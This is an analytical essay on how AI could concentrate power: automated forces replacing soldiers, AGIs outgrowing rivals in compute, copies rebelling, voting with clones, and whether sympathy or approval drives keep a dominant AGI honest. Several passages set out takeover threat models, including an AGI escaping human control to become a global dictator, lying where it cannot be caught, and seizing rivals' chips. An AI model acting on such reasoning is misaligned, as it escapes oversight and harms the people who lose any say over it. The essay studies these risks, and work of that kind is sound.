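A government can usually survive when one person refuses its orders, but it cannot survive if too many do. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced and imprisoned him, and it sent the army in anyway. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

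The fewer people a ruler needs, the less likely he is to face a refusal. Suppose a crackdown requires 20 commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one will probably refuse. If automated forces let him use only two commanders, the chance that both obey rises to about 90%. He can also choose two people more carefully than twenty, and pay them better. This calculation assumes that the commanders decide independently, but real officers watch one another. In Manila, each unit that changed sides made it safer for the next to do so. A mutiny could hardly spread this way with only two commanders.

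The mechanics and programmers who keep automated forces running could refuse too. But there would be few of them, and a ruler could keep them happy, as Roman emperors tried to do with the Praetorian Guard, without giving anyone else a vote.

A parliament could require military AI systems to refuse orders to attack peaceful protesters or stop an election, and let outside inspectors check that they do. Such a system would be harder to bribe than a general. But whoever can retrain it can remove the restriction, so the law would protect people only if no single person or faction controlled the training.

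Weapons might also spread. Von Knebel considers a future in which ordinary groups can afford autonomous drones, which would make revolt dangerous to rulers again. These would be democratic weapons in Orwell's sense. But gangs and terrorists could also get them, and people frightened of drone attacks might well accept a stronger government, as Hobbes would have expected.

### Laws and incomes that depend on the state

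Citizens of democracies still have the vote and most still have useful jobs, so they could pass laws to protect themselves before they lose either. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make this case for a "token tax", a charge on the small units of text that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, the government would receive 10 cents for every $1 an AI company charged for processing. The companies that own the computers would check the figures, and the money would go to the country where people used the model. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act early, because a government that no longer depends on its workers may have no reason to protect them.

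A token tax could replace lost revenue and pay for benefits. It would also make the government more like a rentier state, since its money would come from machines instead of from people who can stop working. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same objection to redistribution in general, because citizens who live on state payments lose leverage over the state while it gains leverage over them. Early legislation would therefore have to protect citizens' power as well as their income, for example by limiting how much of the police a government may automate.

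Any such law also has to survive after the voters who passed it lose their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back after granting it. If automation made revolt impossible, that assumption would have to hold with no threat of revolt to enforce it.

Citizens might instead own the machines. If everyone held shares in AI companies, people could live on the dividends and would have some power as owners. They could vote at shareholders' meetings, fund political parties and move their money abroad. Moving the money may be difficult, though, because a data centre is not much easier to move than an oilfield. Von Knebel points out that oil wealth, which can't be moved abroad, has often gone together with dictatorship, and that AI may turn out to be similar.

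Ownership also depends on the government that enforces it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans could still fight back by voting and suing, but shareholders in a dictatorship would have no such protection.

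People might lose almost all their influence while growing richer, even if nobody confiscated anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an economy in which AI systems earn and spend a growing share of the money and make more of the decisions, so human preferences matter less.

A ruler might also choose to be generous because supporting people would be cheap. If supporting the whole population costs 20 and the elite own 1,000, the support takes 2% of their wealth. If automation raises their wealth to 10,000 and the cost stays the same, it takes 0.2%. But this is only a reason to give people money, and a ruler could do that without giving them a vote. Von Knebel suggests that rulers might provide basic services as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be unusually stable because people would like them.

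### Can democracy outlast the need for people?

The strongest reason to doubt that rulers would take power back is that institutions can long outlast their original causes. Norway, for example, kept its democracy when oil made the country rich. Politicians who grew up in a democracy may believe in it, and those who don't still need votes. Judges can block illegal orders, and parties can organise people against a president who ignores the judges.

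*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* replies that courts, parties and unions are powerful partly because of the people behind them. A court has no army, and a union whose members do no useful work has no labor to withhold. If a president ignored the supreme court today, civil servants might refuse to carry out his orders and strikes might shut down the capital. If machines did the jobs of the civil servants and the strikers, the court would have to rely on the president's respect for the law or his fear of losing the next election, which he might cancel.

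Institutions could still make a large difference, because a ruler first has to gain control of the machines. If parliament, the courts and several rival companies each control some of them, an aspiring dictator would meet resistance from people with machines of their own. The danger is much greater where one office already commands the army, the police and the largest computers.

In recent experience, democratic institutions have often failed when leaders attacked them. According to research that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of the democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a breakdown. The same research found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start sliding but does not help once the slide has begun. In all the countries that slid, the government still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police.

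## Whether AGIs would be roughly equal to one another

If people could no longer resist a ruler's machines, other machines might be able to. Several AGIs with different owners or aims could restrain one another, provided that none could dominate the rest alone for long. Whether AGIs would be roughly equal in this way depends partly on what counts as one AGI. A million copies with the same aims would behave more like one very large agent than like a crowd, so it makes sense to count them as a single AGI for as long as they share those aims.

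In 2026, companies and governments control the compute that AI systems run on. Figures on who has that compute therefore describe AGIs' starting positions, which the AGIs could later change through their own choices.

### Bodies, sleep and allies

One stab wound can kill a person because everything that keeps him alive is in one place. An AGI's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and its owner can keep these in several countries and run copies in many data centres. Suppose an attack on a site has a 50% chance of destroying it, regardless of what happens at other sites. If an AGI runs at ten sites and an enemy attacks them all, the chance of losing every one is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024.

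An AGI's backup can't do anything until it runs on working chips. If an enemy destroys all the data centres but misses the backup, the AGI recovers only if someone has spare chips and wants it back. Backups also have to be stored in a different place from the original. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French company OVHcloud and took millions of websites offline. Customers with backups elsewhere could restore their sites, but some who had kept everything in Strasbourg lost their data permanently.

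The calculation also assumes that the ten attacks are independent, but identical copies share the same flaws. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An enemy who could tamper with an AGI's updates might disable every copy in the same way. Such tampering is the nearest equivalent to Hobbes's "secret machination", and spreading copies across many sites gives little protection against it.

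An AGI would not need to sleep. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI systems can work continuously without fatigue, and while one copy is down for maintenance another can keep watch. A king can post guards at night, but he has to trust them. Officers of the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41. An AGI guarded by copies of itself would have much less reason to fear betrayal.

Human strength also falls within a narrow range. The strongest men can lift a little over 500 kilograms off the floor, perhaps five times what an ordinary untrained man can, and they can't keep getting stronger by spending more money. An AGI can keep adding compute as long as it or its owner can get the chips, electricity and money. Ten times the compute may make it only slightly better at any one task, but also lets it run ten times as many copies.

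Finally, a strong man needs allies, and his allies have wills of their own. If he wants a thousand more soldiers, he has to find a thousand men and give each of them a reason to fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human expertise takes years of training and nobody can copy it directly, whereas replicating an AI system takes only computing resources. Of all these differences, this one probably matters most for shared power, because an AGI with thousands of copies that already agree with it doesn't have to share anything with them, as a man does with the friends he relies on.

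### States, which do not sleep either

States already lack most of the weaknesses of human bodies, as the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza pointed out in his *Political Treatise*, published posthumously in 1677. In chapter 3, section 11, he says that two states relate to each other as two people do in the state of nature, except that a state can guard against being overpowered by another. A person cannot, because he falls asleep every day, is often ill in body or mind, and eventually grows old.

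The political scientist Hedley Bull used this passage in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) to explain why states can live without a common government more easily than individuals can. A state can defend itself whatever the health of any one citizen. Murder is sudden and irreversible, but losing a war has only occasionally meant the physical destruction of the losing people. States are also less equal than individuals, because a great power can overrun a small one that could never do the same to it.

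If Bull is right, AGIs that have backups and run at many sites might have less reason to attack first than people in Hobbes's state of nature, since each could expect to survive a first attack. But for the same reason, a strong AGI would have less reason to offer a weak one equal terms.

The history of states gives some support to both expectations. The American economy is roughly 300 times the size of Luxembourg's, yet Luxembourg is independent, and no state has ever ruled the world. But Luxembourg has powerful allies, and Germany occupied it in both world wars. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland until nothing was left, which is what Tyrrell feared from coalitions of the strong. When states make decisions together, the strong often keep a larger share of the power. For example, only five members of the United Nations can veto a Security Council resolution.

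AGIs would differ from states in two ways that make inequality more dangerous. First, a conquered population can resist. French railway workers under German occupation could sabotage trains, but a captured chip runs whatever its new owner loads onto it. Second, states grow more slowly than AGIs would. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which gives worried neighbours time to find allies.

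### Two AGIs that grow at different rates

Suppose two AGIs start with equal compute, and one doubles its compute every 6 months while the other takes 12. After five years, the faster one has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting amount, and the slower one has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting amount. The faster AGI then has 32 times as much compute as the slower one.

In general, if the doubling times are d₁ and d₂, and both AGIs grow for a time t, the ratio between them is

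2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

which here is 2^(10 − 5) = 32. If the two grow at the same rate, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays constant. An AGI that starts with three times its rival's compute would still have exactly three times as much after five years. Over a long enough period, equal growth rates therefore matter more than an equal start.

Small differences in growth rates add up more slowly. If the doubling times were 7 and 9 months, the faster AGI would be less than four times as large as the slower one after five years, similar to the gap between a champion weightlifter and an ordinary man.

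One AGI could come to have 32 times as much compute as another without exhausting the supply of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The faster AGI in the illustration grows fourfold a year, which is not much faster than the total. If each AGI began with 10% of the world's compute and the total kept growing at 3.3-fold a year, after five years the faster AGI would have about 26% of the total and the slower one about 0.8%.

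The supply of compute may grow more slowly in future. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If the world's total compute grew at that rate, the faster AGI would need slightly more than all of it by the end of the fifth year. Long before then, it could keep up its pace only by outbidding everyone else for chips or taking theirs.

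### One leader and three rivals

Weaker AGIs could respond to a growing leader by uniting against it. Under Lanchester's square law, which applies when all the fighters can attack one another at once, a side's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. Suppose a leader with forces of size 2 faces three rivals with forces of size 1 each. If the rivals attack together, their fighting strength is 3² = 9 against the leader's 2² = 4, so they win with combined forces of size √5, or about 2.2, remaining.

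If the leader can fight its three rivals one at a time, it defeats them all. Its strength falls to √(4 − 1), or about 1.7, after the first fight, about 1.4 after the second, and 1 after the third, which is half what it started with.

Combining the two illustrations shows how long the rivals have to unite. Suppose all four AGIs start equal, and one doubles in strength every 6 months while the others double every 12. After about nine and a half months, the leader is 1.73 times as strong as each rival, which is enough to defeat them one after another. After about 19 months, it is three times as strong as each and can match all of them together. Between those dates, the result depends on whether the rivals unite.

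Three weaker AGIs may well fail to unite against a stronger one. Each would prefer the other two to do the fighting, and the leader can offer one of them a good deal for staying out. They also have to notice in time that the leader is growing faster than they are. European states had decades to watch Germany overtake Britain in steel production, and they still misjudged one another's strength in 1914.

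The square law may not describe a conflict between software systems very well. It assumes that each side loses strength gradually, at a rate that depends on how many attackers it faces. But an attacker who exploits a single flaw in software could disable thousands of copies in a minute, and once the defender has fixed the flaw, extra attackers who know only that flaw add nothing. The advantage of uniting could therefore be much larger or much smaller than 9 to 4.

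### Who has the compute

The leading AI developers are closer in compute than the first illustration might suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five companies or divisions was using at the end of 2025, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing capacity.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Compared with SpaceXAI |
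|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.8 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.9 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.6 times |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1 |

Any two of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together had more compute than OpenAI. If each of the five developers had given its compute to an AGI of equal quality, no one AGI could have expected to dominate the others. However, the estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so Epoch AI cannot be sure which developer had the most compute.

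Relative positions can also change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. A competitor that started with the same amount and tripled it each year would have grown ninefold and ended up with about half as much as OpenAI.

Many of these developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership has become more concentrated even while several developers have stayed close in capability.

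An AGI running on rented chips would be in a weak position if the chips' owner turned against it. Google rents compute to Anthropic, a competitor. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total compute. If Google ended its rental contracts and gave all its chips to DeepMind, DeepMind's compute would more than double and Anthropic's would shrink. Contracts, courts and the loss of rental income make this unlikely today, but they might matter less to an AGI that wanted power and controlled the chips.

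Outside the largest companies, access to computing hardware differs greatly. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports commitments of $811 billion by Google and $57 billion by Apple, one of the richest companies in the world. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and most countries have no comparable site. A few AGIs might therefore be roughly equal to one another but far stronger than everyone else's, as great powers are among states.

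### How quickly others catch up

Compute is only one source of strength. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world.

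A rough calculation suggests that many organisations have enough compute to perform 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days. Those chips would be about a twentieth of the compute that SpaceXAI had in 2025. OpenAI could do it in less than two days using all its compute.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure very bad news for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring large computers, because dangerous systems might soon need too few chips for inspectors to notice. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Even so, an AGI with modest compute and good methods might be nearly as capable per copy as the leader, though the leader could run many more copies.

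Methods spread as researchers change jobs and publish papers, and some companies release their models' weights for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best models whose weights are kept private. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. Several other major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

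Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which promotes open software, puts the lag at 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends this short often don't last.

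Imitation can stop a gap in ability from growing. Suppose a leader's ability doubles every six months and a rival copies each advance four months later. The leader is always 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as capable as the rival. But if progress sped up so that the leader's ability doubled every month, the same four-month delay would make the leader 16 times as capable.

There are signs that progress is speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had unusual access to the company for its analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders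 cannot check the estimate.

A company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away from everyone else. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the true share is below half, because the company would also have added compute to test its researchers' extra ideas. He uses a model in which

progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

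In one model, if AI made research labour ten times as plentiful, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast with the same compute and ten times as fast with ten times the compute. Under this model, an AGI that could copy itself freely but could not get more chips would soon be held back, while one that could also get more chips would find it much easier to extend its lead.

The open-weight figures also have a weakness as evidence about AGIs, because they compare only models that companies have chosen to offer to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An AGI that wanted to dominate its rivals would have good reason to hide its best methods so that its rivals could not copy them.

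Rival AGIs might be able to steal the leading AGI's weights. If a system has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file fits on a one-terabyte drive. A thief with enough chips could run a system as capable as the leader. But the stolen copy would start with the leader's aims, so a rival that ran it without first retraining it would give the leader a foothold on the rival's computers.

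### Cheap attacks and fragile buildings

Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest because a knife costs very little. Hacking has become similarly cheap in at least some conditions. In a test for the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The institute had spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Half of them cost $168 or less, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for the earlier GPT-6 Astra was $429.

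Besides facing no defenders, the model got a head start from a mistake in the network's setup, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking. An AGI defending its own computers would watch them constantly, and it could run the same attacks on itself to find and fix weaknesses.

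Whether attacks that need few resources make weak and strong AGIs more equal depends on how good the defences are. Suppose a weak AGI can make 100 attempts on a leader, and the leader can make 3,200 on the weak AGI. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the weak AGI has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once and the leader is almost certain to, so each has good reason to fear the other. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the weak AGI's chance falls to about 1%, while the leader's is still about 27%. With strong defences on both sides, the AGI that can make more attempts regains the advantage.

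The weak may also have worse tools. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. But worse tools can still do a lot of damage to anyone slow to fix a known weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

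Breaking into a network is also much less final than killing a person. The victim can disconnect the affected computers, restore a backup and carry on. Destroying the computers would do more lasting damage, and large AI data centres are easy to find because each one covers a huge site, draws as much electricity as a city and shows up clearly on satellite photographs. The world had just over 60 very large ones in July 2026, counting those still under construction, and Liang reports that their existing and planned capacity equalled about 27% of all the AI compute then in use.

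Even fewer factories make the chips. One company, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. It prints the smallest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. An attack on these factories would hurt everyone who wanted more chips, but it would hurt a fast-growing leader most. If nobody can add compute, the ratio between two AGIs' compute stays the same. A weak AGI that expected to fall behind by a factor of 32 might therefore prefer that nobody get new chips.

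Suppose the leader would lose 50 by sharing power, and a weaker rival has a 0.2 chance of destroying data centres worth 400 to the leader. The rival's leverage is 0.2 × 400 = 80, so under the rule p × L > C the leader shares power if doing so ends the threat. Some strategists want governments to deter one another with threats like this. But the leader can move its copies to many smaller sites. If the most it could lose in one attack fell to 100, the rival's leverage would fall to 20, and the leader would refuse.

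An AGI would also need some way to carry out a physical attack. Until robots can do the work, it would have to persuade or pay people to plant explosives, or take control of existing weapons. A leading AGI with more money and more copies could attack its rivals in the same ways. If it struck first and destroyed their only data centres, they might be unable to retaliate. Fragile data centres therefore make AGIs more equal only if the weaker ones can survive a first attack, perhaps by hiding some of their chips.

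### Copies that come to disagree

A leader's own copies might also turn against one another. Copies start with the same aims, but whether this makes them allies depends on the aims. Copies that all want a certain company to become as rich as possible share a goal, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, two that both need the last free chips are rivals.

Experience could also divide the copies. A copy that spends a year managing a hospital and another that spends it planning a war will have different memories, and further training on those memories could change what they want. The leader could prevent this by regularly wiping the copies and restarting them from the same weights. But they would then lose what they had learned on the job, which would put the leader at a serious disadvantage against rivals that let their copies learn.

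A few rebel copies would not achieve much. If one copy in a thousand changed its aims, an AGI with a million copies would face 1,000 rebels and still have 999,000 loyal copies to catch them. The leader could also replace a rebel with a fresh copy in minutes, whereas a king who executes a disloyal general has to find and trust another one.

But a larger mutiny might be easier for copies than for soldiers. Hume's tyrant is safe because each of his soldiers may want him gone without knowing that the others do. A copy that turned against its orders after seeing some evidence could guess that other copies who saw the same evidence had probably done so too. They might then rebel together without communicating.

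If half of an AGI's copies rebelled and each side kept the chips it was running on, there would be two AGIs with the same abilities and the same amount of compute. At that moment, they would be more equal than any two human beings. They would stay equal only if neither could add chips faster or strike before the other had moved its backups.

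## Whether social motives or rules could replace equality among AGIs

Rough equality among AGIs probably would not last by itself, because one that could add compute slightly faster than the others would eventually outgrow them. The others would then be like Hume's weak creatures, who depend on the kindness of beings they cannot resist. The strongest AGI's motives might still restrain it, as might rules that the others made while they were strong enough to insist on them.

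### Sympathy and the wish for approval

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, asks whether programmers could give an AGI some of the motives that make people treat one another well. He means a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which picks up almost everything from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the first one learns. In an AGI, programmers would write a reward function to take the place of the steering subsystem.

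Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI with an ordinary reward function would lie and cheat whenever this helped it. He would therefore give it two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when the friend suffers. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* gives the example of Byrnes talking to Zoe. If she seems pleased while paying attention to him, he feels good too, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. Byrnes would not give the AGI the drives that make people pick fights or enjoy an enemy's suffering.

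Sympathy alone could make an AGI disastrous. An AGI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that a desire for approval would prevent this, because in humans it leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a habit of following norms.

Both drives apply only to beings the AGI recognises as worth caring about. Humans care about their families, ignore bacteria and disagree about flies. An AGI might ignore humans, or spend a fortune on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune it to care about people in particular, and expects animals to do well to the extent that people want them to. An AGI tuned this way would have no direct reason to care about a weaker AGI either. Unless programmers made it care about more kinds of beings, these drives might protect humans from the strongest AGI but not other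 AGIs.

### Does honesty depend on the chance of getting caught?

Byrnes spent a long time wondering whether the two drives would still work in an AGI much more powerful than everyone else. He presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist's argument is roughly this:

1. People follow norms largely because they want others to admire them and dread the shame of getting caught.
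2. The dread has force only if there is at least a slight chance of getting caught.
3. Among people of comparable power, there usually is such a chance.
4. A vastly more capable AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect.
5. So the wish for approval would not stop it from lying.

The pessimist adds that an AGI that wanted admiration could get more of it by brainwashing people than by deserving it.

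The optimist disputes the first premise. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which seems to support the pessimist. But he dreads this even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he willingly disagrees in public with someone who will think less of him for it, as long as he is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should worry him more. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and would hate to fail at this even in private. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this kind of pride gives them no reason to manipulate anyone.

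In a comment under the post, *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much*, Byrnes also doubts that people are born wanting social status as such, because genes could hardly specify anything so abstract. This weakens the theory that everyone is secretly pursuing prestige, but the pessimist's case would still hold if pride faded in people who never had to answer to anybody.

The pessimist goes on to say that people with unchecked power often start to behave badly, and that pride may depend on occasional contact with someone who can object. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes acknowledges that Lee's power was not absolute. Lee is also an odd model for anyone who wants shared power, since his party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981.

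The same worry arises in training an AGI to be honest. The AGI would learn what counts as honest from examples that people or software had labelled. If it kept learning from new labels forever, it might find ways to earn the label without being honest. If it stopped, its idea of honesty might no longer make sense as the world changed. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but points out that human societies face much the same choice. He leans towards continued learning.

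He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that "it's not automatic" and requires a particular kind of setup. Fear of getting caught is not enough, because an AGI that felt only fear would wait to act until it had a very good plan.

A commenter on the post proposes making AGIs averse to risk in general, so that they prefer a small guaranteed income to a gamble on taking over. But a takeover becomes less of a gamble as an AGI gains power. If an AGI values the income at 60, ruling the world at 100 and a failed takeover at 0, it will keep the income only while its chance of success is below 60%, and an AGI that has become more powerful than everyone else might have a 99% chance.

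### Evidence from people who could not be caught

In a 2013 experiment, the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result, which nobody could check. Students who reported a number from one to five received that many francs, and those who reported a six received nothing.

About 6.4% of the students reported a six. They had no reason to lie, so they were presumably honest. One honest student in six should roll a six, which suggests that about 6 × 6.4%, or 38%, of all the students were honest. About a fifth seem to have lied to get the full five francs. Others seem to have lied but claimed only four, perhaps to look honest even though nobody could catch them.

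People can also stay honest when they have more to gain from dishonesty. In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it held about $13. They could probably have kept the money without getting into trouble. One explanation is that keeping a wallet with money in it would have made them feel like thieves.

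Both results support the optimist's claim that many people restrain themselves when no one is likely to punish them. But the stakes were low, and everyone involved had grown up among people who could catch and shame them, so neither experiment can show how someone would behave after decades without equals.

King Leopold II of Belgium is a more worrying case. He ruled Belgium under a constitution and had to work with an elected parliament, but he personally controlled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 without any check. His agents there took hostages and killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. He gave up the territory only after missionaries and journalists had exposed the abuses. Power may not explain the whole difference, since Leopold may never have cared about Africans as he did about Belgians. But an AGI could also have too much power and care about too few people.

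### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Byrnes thinks that whether pride survives depends partly on how the AGI acquires it. He gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, people Bob admires think highly of wine connoisseurs, so he becomes one. On the "desire-first" path, Bob starts out loving wine, then comes to admire others who love it and feels proud to be like them.

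The person-first path is risky for an AGI. If programmers make it want the approval of a man called Hugh, it can win that approval by coming across well, without being honest. It is therefore likely to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, and may then lie and cheat to please him.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first path. He would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in telling the truth. He believes he became scrupulously honest this way himself. But he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism, and admits he may like the idea because it is familiar. One voice in his dialogue calls it a Rube Goldberg plan and doubts it would survive an unprecedented imbalance of power. This doubt is serious because the plan is supposed to work under that imbalance.

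Safe motives might not have to resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour whenever an AI has an opportunity to go rogue. This standard is easier for a weak AI to meet, because it has few such opportunities, than for an AGI that nobody could stop, which would have them all the time.

Even an AGI with excellent motives might not share power. Byrnes considers one that cares about people and acts on its own to protect them from dangerous rivals. He expects it to escape human control and become a global dictator, though he hopes it would be kind and might eventually step down. Sympathy gives such a ruler a reason to keep its subjects happy, but to share power it would also have to value their having a say, and programmers would have to get that separate motive right.

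### One delegate for each citizen

Rules do not depend on what an AGI feels, but somebody has to enforce them, and it is hard to say who would do so against an agent that had become more powerful than all the rest.

One possible rule is that everyone gets an equal amount of AI. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen one AI agent as a political delegate. The agent would learn its owner's opinions and vote on every bill accordingly, and the owner could step in at any time. A large country could then have direct democracy without everyone having to read thousands of pages of legislation.

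This would divide votes equally, but one company could still own most of the chips. A stronger rule would also give each citizen an equal allotment of compute. If people could rent out their allotments, though, the equality would soon disappear. In a town of 1,000 people with one unit each, a company that rented 400 people's units would have 400 times as much compute as anyone who kept their own. The law could ban renting, just as it bans selling votes, but then people could not pool their compute to design a new drug.

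If most of the delegates ran on the same model, whoever controlled its updates could influence many votes at once. A bill that would have failed by 48% to 52% would pass if tampering turned 3 in every 100 delegates from no to yes. Lavi recognises the danger of manipulation and suggests adopting a constitution that is hard to change and letting citizens choose their delegates' sources of information.

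Lavi is less worried about the loss of the secret ballot and suggests that people may no longer need it once political power is widely distributed. This seems unwise, because secrecy matters most when someone is becoming strong enough to punish people for how they vote.

Enforcement troubles Lavi most. A central authority would have to build the system and then give up its own power, so citizens would need leaders who did not want to keep that power. Lavi calls this almost paradoxical but argues that the system has a slight chance of being adopted if someone develops it, and none if nobody does. That is a fair reason to develop it, but the delegates would still have no way to make an AGI obey a vote it had lost.

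### Votes for copies

If AGIs had votes, one of them could take over without breaking any law. If one AGI in an electorate of 100 made 101 copies of itself and each copy got a vote, the AGI and its copies would have 102 votes and everyone else would have 99. The AGI could then pass whatever it liked without persuading anyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take this problem seriously because they think some machine minds could deserve moral consideration, and perhaps political rights. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop anyone from winning elections with "voting-clones". One solution is to make the creator share its vote with its copies. In the example, each of the 102 would have 1/102 of a vote, so together they would have one vote out of 100, as the original AGI did. Another is to limit reproduction,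 with quotas or by making the creator put up enough money to support the new minds.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

Sharing a vote is reasonable while the copies agree. It becomes unfair if they develop their own opinions, because a copy that had lived independently for twenty years would still have only about a hundredth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status. But they accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

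An AGI could also get around the rule by making new minds that differed slightly from itself. To prevent this, the law would have to cover every mind the AGI made, even though human parents do not share their votes with their adult children.

Limiting an AGI's votes would not limit its strength either. If all 201 voters in the example did equal amounts of work, the AGI and its copies would do about half of it but have only 1% of the votes. They would have good reason to demand more, as Belgian miners did in 1893, and could organise a strike much more easily. A quota on copies would avoid this, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on votes, because an AGI could run extra copies in secret.

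Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor privately owned computers. A digital inspector could search a machine, report any crimes and then delete everything else it had seen to protect the owner's secrets. They also imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that would permanently enforce an agreement or a constitution. Two rivals who did not trust each other could build one together and check that they both understood it. However, the more skilful rival might hide a flaw that the other could not find. The less skilful rival could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but only if it could design one good enough.

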